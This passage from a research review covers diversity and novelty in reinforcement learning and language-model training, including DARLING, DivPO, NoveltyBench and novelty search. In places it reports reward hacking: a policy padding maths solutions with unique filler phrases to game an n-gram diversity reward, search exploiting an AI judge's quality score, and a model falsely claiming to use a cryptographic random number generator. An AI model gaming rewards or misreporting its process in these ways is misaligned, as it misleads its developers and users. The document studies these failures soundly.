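The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the navigation tasks. When the discriminator cannot tell the three policies apart, $q$ is 1/3 and the second term is about −0.55. When it assigns 90 per cent probability to the right policy, the term is about −0.05, so a policy gains by going where the others don't. The term applies only while the policy's total learned reward is at least 90 per cent of the anchor's, which keeps the policy from behaving badly just to be different. Driss and colleagues also suspend the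 term for a while after each update of the reward model, so that the policies first adapt to the reward learned from the new answers.

With four answers in a simple navigation task, PB² scored −211 on the hidden true reward, where higher is better. QPA, which takes its comparisons from a single policy's current behaviour, scored −406. PB²'s advantage disappeared with ten answers, when it scored −127 and QPA scored −112. In a maze, by contrast, PB² was the worst of five methods with eight answers and the best with 20. Each figure averages only five runs, which varied widely, so the differences at particular amounts of feedback are uncertain.

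PB² had its clearest advantage over QPA when the simulated judge was unreliable. When the judge made no errors, the two methods did about equally well on simulated walking robots. Driss and colleagues then had the judge answer at random whenever the true rewards of two clips were within 10 per cent of each other. On one walking task, PB² scored about 750, compared with about 400 for QPA. Training several reward models and giving one to each policy, a common way to represent uncertainty about what people want, did no better than QPA because the models soon became nearly the same.

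These results don't show that people would find the comparisons easier. The simulated judge guesses when two clips are about equally good, whereas a person might guess because the clips look alike. Clips that look completely different can still be hard to choose between. PB² also doesn't learn what people consider different. Its discriminator can distinguish two policies by a small shift in posture that a viewer wouldn't notice.

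### Keeping variety within limits people want

*Controlled Diversity with Preference* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023) is about *skill discovery*, in which one network learns many behaviours and a reward encourages them to be distinguishable. It gives the example of a robot that explores every way of using a kitchen knife, which will discover some that injure people. The proposed method learns a reward model from comparisons and keeps only the states that score above a threshold. Skills then have to differ from one another within those states.

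Skills that an algorithm can tell apart can still look the same to people. When the method had to separate the skills of HalfCheetah, a simulated robot, by joint positions and speeds, it learned nothing useful. Hussonnois and colleagues then measured difference in the last hidden layer of the reward model, assuming that this layer represents what matters to people. With simulated preferences for running backwards, the robot learned to run backwards at various speeds, much as it did when the researchers chose speed by hand as the measure of difference.

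That result only partly supports the assumption. A model trained to predict which behaviour people prefer has to represent differences in quality, and the simulated judge judged only speed. Two gaits that look very different but are equally good could therefore have nearly the same representation. Similarity judgements measure how different behaviours look more directly, whereas preferences are better for identifying where variety is welcome. The threshold also matters. HalfCheetah's speeds varied most at a middle threshold and less at a high one, because only the best behaviours then qualified.

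Restricting the states a robot aims for doesn't control how it gets there. A robot could deliver a glass of water to the right place while carrying it on its back. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) therefore adds a learned preference reward at every step to the reward for variety. A weight sets the balance between the two, and one version of the method learns skills for a range of weights, so a user can choose the balance after training.

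In a simulated room with hazards, a controller that used these skills reached 98.5 per cent of its goals with an average safety cost of 6.7. With skills learned for variety alone, it reached 99.5 per cent with a safety cost of 12.0. A method that put the learned preferences first and variety second was the safest, with a safety cost of 3.9, but reached only 68.9 per cent of the goals, perhaps because its skills covered less of the room. With just 40 comparisons, the preferences had almost no effect, and the skills were about as safe as those learned for variety alone.

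Most of the comparisons in that work were simulated too, but one experiment used human ones. The researchers themselves gave 1,400 answers in an hour and trained a reward model on them. This model then replaced the person during training. The results were similar to those with simulated preferences, but noisier. Because the researchers knew the task well and didn't judge the new skills as they appeared, the experiment shows only that the method tolerates some human inconsistency.

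*Improving through Interaction* (2026) tested three algorithms with fourteen participants, aged 19 to 32, who repeatedly ranked three robot movements in physical and social tasks. Participants also rated how well each algorithm adapted to them and how easy it was to use. From the rankings, the algorithms learned which movements people preferred, not which ones they saw as different. A comparable test of QDHF or DivHF would have people judge similarity while the robot is still searching, then ask them whether the final archive contains the kinds of variety they had in mind.

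## Training language models to give different answers

A quality-diversity search gives its user an archive to choose from, but someone who asks a chatbot for a joke gets one answer at a time, so any variety has to come from the policy that produces the answers. To train a policy for variety, researchers need a measure of difference that is practical to compute for hundreds of thousands of answers. Counting shared words and comparing embeddings both take little computation, but they miss much of what people mean by a different answer.

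### Different words and different answers

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives the example of someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. The replies "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" mean the same thing in this context, though they have no words in common. "Not much" and "Pretty much everything" share a word but have opposite meanings.

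Tevet and Berant tested which measures detect differences in content. They had online workers write five responses to a prompt, as different as possible, then pick one of those responses and rephrase it five times. A good measure should separate the varied sets from the rephrased ones. The table shows the percentage of sets each measure classified correctly with the best possible cut-off. Guessing would get 50 per cent.

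| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Sentence completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 77 | 67 | 68 |
| Sentence embeddings | 90 | 79 | 81 |
| Human ratings | 95 | 81 | 89 |

Word counts did badly because a rephrased answer deliberately uses different words to say the same thing. Embeddings did much better and almost matched people on replies, and newer embeddings may do better. But an embedding distance combines every kind of difference into one number, so a story's embedding can change just because its characters have new names.

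In pilot tests, people rated a varied set of responses as less diverse if it was badly written, so Tevet and Berant had raters judge the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. Rating the whole set worked better than rating the similarity of every pair and averaging, and it cost a third as much.

### Whether a second answer is worth reading

*NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) instead counts two answers as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as the same answer. This yes-or-no test provides the cut-off that similarity judgements lack.

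The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers themselves, with one of them responsible for the work. They used 1,000 pairs to train an equivalence classifier, which predicts the label for a new pair. On the other 100 pairs, the classifier agreed with the labels 79 per cent of the time, although the paper's appendix gives 71 per cent. With so few test pairs, a measured accuracy of 79 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy of about 70 to 86 per cent. The labels also reflect the views of a very small group, and other readers might judge equivalence differently.

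To count the different answers in a sample, the software goes through them in order and compares each one with a randomly chosen member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group whose chosen member the classifier labels as equivalent, or starts a new group if none matches. The number of groups at the end is the number of distinct answers.

This procedure assumes that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C, but judgements of usefulness need not work that way. Suppose someone wants ideas for a rainy afternoon. A suggests reading a novel in a café, B suggests spending the afternoon in a café, and C suggests meeting a friend in a café. Someone who has seen B may gain little from A or C, but someone who has seen A could still benefit from C. If A and C come first, they start separate groups and B joins one of them, so the count is 2. If B is one of the first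 two, those two share a group. The count is then 1 if the software compares the last answer with B, and 2 if it compares it with the other answer in the group.

Classifier errors have the same effect. If three answers are equivalent and the classifier judges each pair correctly 79 per cent of the time, independently, it has a 39 per cent chance of wrongly separating exactly one pair. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise, but the count for a single prompt is unreliable.

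Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers. In ten samples, GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct answers on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times it was asked for the best car to get in 2023, while eight of the researchers named eight different cars. Small models often gave more varied answers, such as Llama 3.2 1B, which gave 6.74 distinct answers.

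Since a model can give many different bad answers, the benchmark also has a combined measure. It assumes that after each answer, a user asks for another with probability 0.8, so later answers count for less. For ten answers, the measure is a weighted average:

$$U = \frac{n_1 u_1 + 0.8\, n_2 u_2 + \dots + 0.8^9\, n_{10} u_{10}}{1 + 0.8 + \dots + 0.8^9}$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, estimated from a reward model, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.2 out of 10. Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27, even though Llama gave more than twice as many distinct answers.

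### Rewarding answers that are both good and different

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalence classifier as part of the training reward. Its method, DARLING, builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt. GRPO makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The group gives the trainer a set of answers to compare, which an ordinary reward model does not receive.

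Scoring the whole group for diversity would not work. Every answer would receive the same reward, so none would be above or below the average, as Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) show in *Sample What You Say*. Each answer needs its own share of the credit. DARLING gives answer $y_i$ in a group of $n$ the score

$$\text{Div}(y_i) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

where $d$ is 1 if the classifier judges two answers different and 0 if it judges them equivalent. (The paper's text defines $d$ the other way round, but its worked example requires this version.) The score is the share of the other answers that differ from this one. The reward multiplies it, after scaling to between 0 and 1, by the quality score $r$:

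$$r_{\text{DARLING}}(x, y_i) = r(x, y_i) \times \text{Div}(y_i)$$

In Li and colleagues' example, a model writes four short jokes about programming. Two rely on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two differ from those and from each other. Each bug joke differs from two of the three other jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. The other two each have a diversity of 1. Suppose the quality scores are 0.9 for both bug jokes, 0.7 for the third joke and 0.2 for the fourth.

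| Joke | Quality | Lead over average, quality only | Quality × diversity | Lead over average, DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug joke 1 | 0.9 | +0.225 | 0.6 | +0.075 |
| Bug joke 2 | 0.9 | +0.225 | 0.6 | +0.075 |
| Third joke | 0.7 | +0.025 | 0.7 | +0.175 |
| Fourth joke | 0.2 | −0.475 | 0.2 | −0.325 |

Training on quality alone mainly reinforces the bug jokes. DARLING reinforces the third joke most and still discourages the fourth, which is different but bad.

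Li and colleagues chose multiplication partly because adding the two scores requires putting them on the same scale. But the product depends on the zero point of the quality score, which a Bradley-Terry reward model leaves arbitrary. If every quality score in the example were 5 points higher, the bad joke would get 5.2 and each bug joke only 3.9. With negative quality scores, more diversity would lower the reward. In practice the choice made little difference. Adding standardised scores gave 5.23 distinct answers on NoveltyBench, and multiplying gave 5.49.

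Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real users, with eight answers per prompt. The table shows the number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench, and how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, after correcting for length.

| | 8B: distinct | 8B: win rate | 70B: distinct | 70B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.28 | 31.9 | 2.95 | 44.6 |
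| Quality reward only | 2.08 | 48.7 | 2.31 | 73.3 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2 | 4.26 | 80.4 |

The smaller model lost more than half its variety under the quality reward and kept all of it under DARLING. The larger model started with less variety and gained some.

DARLING's higher win rates come partly from a change to GRPO, which normally takes the difference between each answer's reward and the group's average and divides it by the spread of rewards in the group. This division magnifies small differences that may be only noise. DARLING leaves it out, while the quality-only runs in the table keep it. Without the division, quality-only training of the 8B model reached a win rate of 52.6 per cent, so the change explains more than half of DARLING's advantage in quality. That training still gave only 2.28 distinct answers, so the change alone explains almost none of the advantage in diversity.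 DARLING does depend on the change, though, and gave only 3.35 distinct answers with the division left in.

Training and evaluation also share human labels. Li and colleagues trained a new classifier to handle longer texts, but they used the same labelled pairs as NoveltyBench's classifier and reached a similar accuracy of 78 per cent. If the labels have a quirk that a policy can exploit, both classifiers will probably reward it. A creative-writing benchmark judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides more independent evidence. The 8B model's rating rose from 659 with the quality reward to 905 with DARLING, and its stories did especially well on originality and avoiding cliché. However, these are an AI's ratings of individual stories, so they don't measure how varied a person would find them.

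Some of the published examples suggest that part of the variety is superficial. In one, a user asks for the name of one shop for a leather wallet and says that they don't need the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it recommended Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, each time with several lines of reasons that the user had declined. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the trained model gave 53 twice, 73 once and 67 once, and in three of the four answers it falsely attributed the number to a cryptographic random number generator.

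### Different solutions in mathematics

Multiplying quality by diversity suits mathematics better, because a correct answer scores 1 for quality and a wrong one scores 0. Wrong answers therefore get no reward for being different, and correct answers get a higher reward if they use less common methods.

NoveltyBench's labels don't cover mathematics, so Li and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B judge whether pairs of solutions used different strategies, and trained another classifier on its judgements. That classifier's 89 per cent accuracy measures agreement with an AI judge, and mathematicians might group the solutions differently. Such disagreement wouldn't undermine the benefit to problem-solving, because a separate program checks the final answers.

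The researchers trained two Qwen3 models and tested them on four sets of competition problems. With the correctness reward alone, the 4-billion-parameter model had an average 23.4 per cent chance of solving a problem in one attempt and a 53.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. With DARLING, those chances were 26.9 and 61.0 per cent. For the 14-billion-parameter model, DARLING raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts from 60.0 to 70.2 per cent.

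The gain was largest on the hardest set, from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The small model solved about 27 per cent of these problems within 128 attempts both before and after ordinary training, and 39 per cent after training with DARLING. Three of the four sets have only 30 problems, so the individual figures are rough, but both models improved on all four. A policy that keeps trying different methods finds some solutions that a single method would miss, and training can then reinforce them.

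Li and colleagues also tried replacing the diversity score with a measure that needs no classifier, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer to the same prompt. For general requests, quality was similar to DARLING's, but the model gave only 3.59 distinct answers on NoveltyBench. In mathematics, the chance of success in one attempt fell to 22.5 per cent, slightly lower than after training with no diversity reward.

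The policy had learned to produce unusual word sequences without solving problems differently. It switched to another language or added remarks about how hard the problem was. In one solution to a geometry problem, the answer was followed by comments on which parts had been confusing, a predicted difficulty rating and a remark about looking forward to similar problems in four dimensions. Almost every phrase in this extra text was unique, and it carried no penalty because the checker evaluated only the final answer.

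### Building variety into preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns directly from pairs of answers, so there is no reward to multiply. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes which pairs it learns from. Ordinary DPO often uses the highest-scoring answer in a sample as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. The paper's method, DivPO, instead uses the most unusual of the good answers as the preferred one and the most typical of the bad answers as the rejected one.

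A setting, $\rho$, determines which answers count as good or bad. Suppose a reward model scores a hundred jokes from 0 to 10. With $\rho$ at 30 per cent, the preferred joke is the most unusual one that scores at least 7, and the rejected joke is the most typical one that scores at most 3. At $\rho = 0$ the method is ordinary DPO. Raising $\rho$ increases diversity but lets weaker answers count as good.

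Lanchantin and colleagues tried three ways of finding the unusual answer: the probability the policy gives it, how often its words appear in the sample, and an AI judge's choice. None needs people to judge how different the answers are. Probability is the simplest measure but the crudest, because odd phrasing can make an answer improbable, and ten odd phrasings of the same joke would all count as unusual.

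One test asked for a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation. The original Llama model named the person Astrid more than 10 per cent of the time. The researchers sampled 10,000 descriptions from each model and counted the different names, cities and occupations as a share of valid descriptions. The average was 24 per cent for the original model, 9 per cent after DPO and 54 per cent after DivPO, when both methods collected new samples throughout training. All valid descriptions had the same reward, so the pairs trained the model to produce rare ones more often and common ones less often. A KL penalty can't do that, because it preserves the original proportions among outputs with equal reward.

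In another test, models listed five words for a story with a given title. With $\rho$ at 30 per cent, DivPO's lists had 74.6 per cent more distinct words than DPO's, but their reward model score was 6.4 per cent lower. The AI judge seemed to be the weakest way of choosing pairs. It raised the number of distinct words by only 2 per cent over the original model, while choosing by probability raised it by 35 per cent. But counting words favours methods that select rare words, so we can't tell from this test which method produced the most varied ideas.

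Li and colleagues later compared DivPO with DARLING on the 8B Llama model. DivPO gave 4.34 distinct answers out of ten and had a win rate of 43.5 per cent, both lower than DARLING's. DivPO still kept much more variety than training on quality alone, and it doesn't need an equivalence classifier. DivPO and DARLING also use different training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the classifier.

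### Asking a language model for both judgements

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) search for varied texts without changing the policy. They use MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution of each kind. A language model writes new texts based on ones already in the archive, and an AI judge estimates how good each text is and which cell of the archive it belongs in. For stories about a spy and a politician, one dimension of the archive ran from romance to horror and another from a happy ending to a tragic one.

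People agreed with the AI judge 83 per cent of the time about which kind of text a story or opinion piece was, and with one another 80 per cent of the time. In people's combined rating of quality and variety, the search scored only slightly higher than repeatedly using one fixed prompt with three examples (0.772 against 0.767). The raters were the researchers and some of their colleagues, who did not know which method had produced each text. For poems, the search scored 130 and plain requests scored 76, but GPT-4 both wrote and judged the poems.

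The AI judge's quality estimates mostly matched human ratings, but they matched less well between 0.995 and 1, the high estimates that the search favoured. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrases that raised the estimate without improving the text.

Someone also has to name the dimensions in advance. When the dimension was whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero at the expense of the interaction between the two characters. An equivalence classifier doesn't need a list of dimensions, because a reader can notice any difference that makes a second answer worth having. With named dimensions, though, a user can ask for a particular kind of variety and see which kinds are missing from the archive.

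### How diversity rewards get exploited

The simplest way for a model to earn a reward for diversity alone is to give answers that are bad in unusual ways. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists irrelevant, malformed, wordy and superficially different answers as ways to exploit such a reward. Its method gives an answer credit for diversity only if the answer's quality passes a threshold that depends on the prompt, and subtracts penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and formatting errors. It also measures the distance to the most similar answer in the group, not the average distance to all of them, so a single duplicate removes all of an answer's credit for diversity. In the example with four jokes, two identical bug jokes would each get 0 instead of 2/3.

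Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, needed several safeguards of this kind. They first trained models further on creative writing, then used GRPO with ten stories per prompt. An AI judge classified each story by genre, tone and style, and a story received a higher reward if the group was spread evenly over the categories. The reward also increased if the story's characters and places had names that the other stories didn't use. A model could exploit this by filling stories with names, so the researchers capped the number that counted. They also added a length penalty to stop stories from getting shorter, and gave no reward for diversity unless a story passed at least two of three basic quality checks.

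They also tested replacing the categories with embedding distance. The distance between stories nearly doubled, from 0.125 to 0.230, but the score for variety of style fell from 0.291 to 0.237, below that of the original model. The full method produced almost as large a distance, 0.226, and raised the style score to 0.644. The comparison favours the full method because it trained on the style score, but it shows that stories can move apart in an embedding without varying in a way that a reader would care about.

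People's ratings support the same conclusion. Three evaluators rated sets of five stories from 1 to 5. A rival method, Diversified DPO, had the largest embedding distance, but only 1.7 per cent of its stories were complete. The evaluators gave it 2.95 for diversity and 1.79 for quality, compared with 3.87 and 4.02 for Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's method. The gap between the two methods was a third as large on the automatic measure of diversity. The researchers suggest that people give less credit for variety when the stories are poor, as Tevet and Berant's raters did. If variety matters because it gives readers more worthwhile choices, this may be a sensible judgement rather than a bias.

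### When more variety is the wrong target

An even spread of genres does not suit some requests. A writer who asks for ghost story ideas probably does not want equal numbers of romances and westerns. Some requests state how often each answer should appear, and for these, extra variety is an error.

Arabi and colleagues give the example of a coin that should land heads 0.5 per cent of the time. When asked to flip it, a small Qwen model gave heads a probability of 67.8 per cent, although such models can usually describe the distribution correctly. A diversity reward wouldn't fix this. If the classifier treats heads and tails as different answers, the rarer side always gets the higher diversity score, so training pushes the model towards 50 per cent heads, which is 100 times the correct rate.

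Their alternative rewards answer $i$, with outcome $x_i$, by

$$A_i = 2\left(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

where $q(x_i)$ is the stated probability of the outcome and $\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)$ is its share among the other answers in the group. Suppose 41 of 64 flips are heads. For each of these, 40 of the other 63 flips are also heads, so the reward is $2(0.005 - 0.635) = -1.26$. Each tails gets $2(0.995 - 0.349) = +1.29$. The reward reaches zero, on average, when the model's frequencies match the stated ones.

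DARLING's diversity score has nearly the same form. The share of other answers that differ from $y_i$ is $1 - \hat{p}_{-i}$, where $\hat{p}_{-i}$ is the share equivalent to it. If all outcomes have the same target probability, $q$ is a constant that GRPO removes by subtracting the group's average, so the two rewards differ only in scale. DARLING therefore trains the policy to give each distinct answer equally often among equally good answers.

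After training with the new reward, the model's probability of heads fell to 4.1 per cent, which is much better but still eight times too high. On kinds of distribution it had not been trained on, its median error (the gap between actual and stated frequencies, beyond what chance would produce) fell from 0.589 to 0.376. Training directly on the stated probabilities reduced the error to 0.406, but the model's score on an instruction-following test dropped from 51 to 28 per cent. With the new reward, that score stayed at about 53 per cent.

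The method also worked for simulated survey answers, where the prompt stated how people in a given country had responded. On this task and on drawing coloured balls from an urn, it reduced error by 80 to 92 per cent, while scores on a test of general knowledge fell by about 2 points. If 90 per cent of a country's people agree with a statement, few simulated respondents should disagree, even though a more even split would look more diverse. But the method requires a list of possible outcomes and a target for each, which no one can supply for jokes or stories.

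For many ordinary questions, it isn't clear whether answers should vary. Zhang and colleagues point out that one person asked repeatedly for the best car will keep naming the same one, while a crowd will name many, so a model could imitate people by repeating its answer or by varying it. They consider consistency essential for medical and legal help, but warn that it can impose a single view on everyone who asks. Labelling two car recommendations as different doesn't establish whether the next user should get a different one.

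## Judging whether something is new

Judging whether a joke is new requires comparing it with a *record*, such as all published jokes, or with the memory of a particular *observer*. Diversity rewards such as DARLING's compare it only with other jokes from the same batch, which isn't enough. A joke that is new to a child may be familiar to a comedian, so "new" has a definite meaning only in relation to a particular record or observer.

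### Distance from an archive

*Novelty search* is an evolutionary algorithm that rewards new behaviour instead of good performance. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) introduced it for problems where rewarding progress leads a search away from the solution. In a maze, a search that rewards robots for finishing near the exit may settle on robots that stop in a dead end beside it, because the actual route first leads away from the exit.

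In the fuller account, *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), the novelty of a behaviour $x$ is its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest behaviour. If the score is above a threshold, the new behaviour joins the archive permanently. When the task is walking, the first robots fall over, and each new way of falling scores well. Once the archive holds the common falls, a robot has to stay upright for a while to score well. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, novelty search solved mazes in significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded closeness to the exit. It also produced robots that walked significantly further than those from a search with walking as its objective.

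The same behaviour scores lower as the archive fills. Suppose robots move along a corridor, distance is the gap between their stopping points, $k$ is 2 and the threshold is 3. The table shows what a robot that stops at 10 metres would score at three stages of the search, ignoring the current population.

| Stopping points in the archive (metres) | Two nearest | Novelty of stopping at 10 metres |
|---|---|---|
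| 0, 2, 3 | 3 and 2 | 7.5 |
| 0, 2, 3, 9 | 9 and 3 | 4.0 |
| 0, 2, 3, 9, 11 | 9 and 11 | 1.0 |

The robot would enter the archive at either of the first two stages but not at the third.

Averaging over neighbours can miss an exact copy. If the archive holds 0, 2, 3 and 10, a second robot that stops at 10 metres is at distances of 0 and 7 from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 3.5 and gets in. Lehman and Stanley used 15 neighbours in their mazes, and *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) found that this number also worked best in its tests on the medium and hard mazes. With 15 neighbours at similar distances, one exact copy lowers the score by only about a fifteenth. This does little harm in a search, because the search soon fills the area anyway. But a single earlier copy is enough to show that an invention isn't new, so the distance to the nearest item is the better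 measure for inventions.

### Why a label of "new" expires

Suppose raters label jokes as new or old in January, and a reward model learns to predict their labels. One of the new jokes becomes famous in February. The raters would now call it old, but its score stays the same because the reward model's only input is the joke. Training a policy against the reward model makes this worse, because the policy can tell the same joke to thousands of users and still earn the reward for a new one. The reward model may also have learned features that new jokes shared in January, such as a topical subject, and will keep rewarding them.

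Collecting fresh labels helps only until those expire too. A lasting model of novelty needs the record as an input, but nobody can show a rater millions of jokes before each answer. The solution is to learn the measure of difference separately from the record. *BR-NS* (2021) writes novelty search's score in a general form that allows this. With $M$ for the record, it is

$$N(y; M) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} d\left(\phi(y), \phi(u_i)\right)$$

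where $\phi$ places each item in a space and $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are the items in $M$ nearest to $y$. Researchers usually design $\phi$ by hand, but it could be an embedding fitted to triplet judgements of similarity. Two coffee puns remain alike after everyone has heard them, so these judgements last much longer than labels of "new". Keeping novelty up to date then only requires adding new jokes to $M$.

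*BR-NS* trains one network to reproduce the output of another on the behaviours found so far, and a large mismatch between the two outputs indicates a new behaviour. Instead of keeping an archive, it stores the record of past behaviours in the trained network's weights, which must be updated as the search goes on.

The most challenging part of novelty search, according to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), is describing behaviours so that a program can compare them. A learned embedding would help with this, but people would still have to say separately how different a joke must be from the nearest old one to count as new. The paper also reports that novelty search gets lost in domains with few restrictions, where most unusual things are worthless, and proposes having people choose the promising ones.

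### Novelty that an observer can learn from

Pages of random letters can all be far apart in an embedding, but few people would want a machine that keeps producing them. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, exclude such cases by requiring that an observer can also learn from what is new. Their definition applies to a system that produces a sequence of items. An observer who has seen the first $t$ items tries to predict a later item $T$, with an expected error of $\ell(t, T)$. The sequence is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, some still later item $T'$ is harder to predict:

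$$\ell(t, T') > \ell(t, T)$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always makes a later item easier to predict. For all $t < t' < T$,

$$\ell(t', T) < \ell(t, T)$$

Suppose an engineering student looks through a series of aircraft designs. After 10 designs, the student's prediction error would be 3 on design 20 and 5 on design 30, so the designs are getting harder to predict. After 15 designs, the error on design 30 falls to 4, because the student learned something about it from the extra five. A mouse could find the same designs unpredictable but would learn nothing from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might find nothing new in them.

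A television showing random noise fails the test of novelty because the observer soon learns how the noise is distributed, and after that, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching to channels with unrelated kinds of noise, the observer keeps being surprised, but the sequence isn't learnable because past channels don't help to predict the next.

Memory also matters. Hughes and colleagues describe a person who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles and eventually starts to forget the early ones. If the reader has forgotten what a derivative is, an article on the chain rule will be harder, so a longer reading history no longer guarantees better predictions.

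The definition is hard to turn into a training signal. It applies to whole sequences, so it can't be used to judge whether one joke is new, although the error $\ell(t, T)$ could serve as a novelty score for a single item. This score works if the observer is a model whose predictions a program can read. If the observer is a person, researchers have to ask them, and the answers depend on what that person knows.

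### What experts call new

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reports a study in which experts judged the novelty of research proposals without knowing who had written them. Forty-nine researchers each proposed one study of prompting methods on one of seven topics. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics, and a language model rewrote all the proposals in one style. Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 reviews. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84. AI ideas that one of the study's authors had picked by hand averaged 5.81.

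The comparison was somewhat unequal. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the agent relied on extensive sampling and retrieval, while each person contributed one idea. The agent generated 4,000 candidate ideas per topic and ranked them. Of the 49 people, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the 49 placed their idea only in the top 43 per cent of ideas they had worked on.

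The agent's results also show that a system can produce novel ideas without much diversity. Only about 200 of its 4,000 ideas on a topic were not near-duplicates of earlier ones, yet reviewers judged its top-ranked ideas more novel than the human ones.

A high rating for novelty means that the reviewer doesn't know of anything similar. In 80 of the 298 reviews that Si and colleagues collected, the reviewer linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not new. Similar papers may also exist where reviewers linked to none. Two reviewers who have read different papers can also disagree without either being careless. When the researchers split each idea's reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed 56 per cent of the time on whether it belonged near the top or the bottom, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

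Experts give different answers when they are asked to find a source. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 AI-written research documents. The experts judged that 24 per cent of the documents paraphrased earlier work or borrowed significantly from it, without acknowledgement. The true share could be higher because the experts may have missed some sources, though how much borrowing is "significant" is a matter of judgement.

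For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from the first study. People had written 19 of the ideas and the agent had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper about it. Another 58 researchers then wrote 181 reviews of the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

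| Average score | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |

The AI ideas lost their lead in novelty, and the small lead the human ideas held afterwards could easily be due to chance. The growth of published work doesn't explain the drop, because about as much time had passed for the human ideas and their score hardly changed. The researchers who carried out the ideas changed only experimental details, not the proposed methods.

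More probably, the first ratings partly measured how promising a proposal sounded. In the first study, novelty scores correlated with excitement scores at 0.72. After the experiments, reviewers could see weak results and missing comparisons with earlier methods, which make an idea less impressive but not less new. A reward model trained on ratings of proposals would therefore learn to favour ideas that sound new and exciting to people who have half an hour to read them. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were 43 projects and the two rounds had different reviewers, but novelty scores fell more for AI ideas than for human ideas, and the difference was statistically significant.

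### Testing a judge by changing the record

An AI judge can search far more literature than a person, but this has not yet made AI judges reliable. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compared language models with experts on 1,381 research ideas. The models' explanations closely resembled the experts', but their verdicts often differed. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* describes a checker that retrieves related papers before it judges an idea. Its scores correlated at 0.384 with expert ratings of 93 ideas, almost the same as GPT-5 Mini's 0.385.

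Two judges searching the same literature can also disagree about what counts as new. In *rTaste* (2026), a test of research agents' scientific taste, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both searched the same collection of preprints for work similar to 415 proposed experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 387 of the experiments distinct from existing work, while GPT-6.1 Sol labeled 298 distinct. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether an experiment was distinct or a close variant of something published.

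Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested judges without relying on anyone's opinion of novelty. They had a model disguise each of 95 recent papers as four new proposals, 380 in all. A judge received each proposal with a list of up to 20 papers. The judge should reject the proposal as old if the list included the original paper, and accept it if the researchers had removed the original. They also tested the judges on 400 AI-generated ideas that were new relative to the papers provided and that later papers had at least partly realised.

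| Novelty check | Disguises rejected, original in list | Disguises rejected, original removed | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96% |
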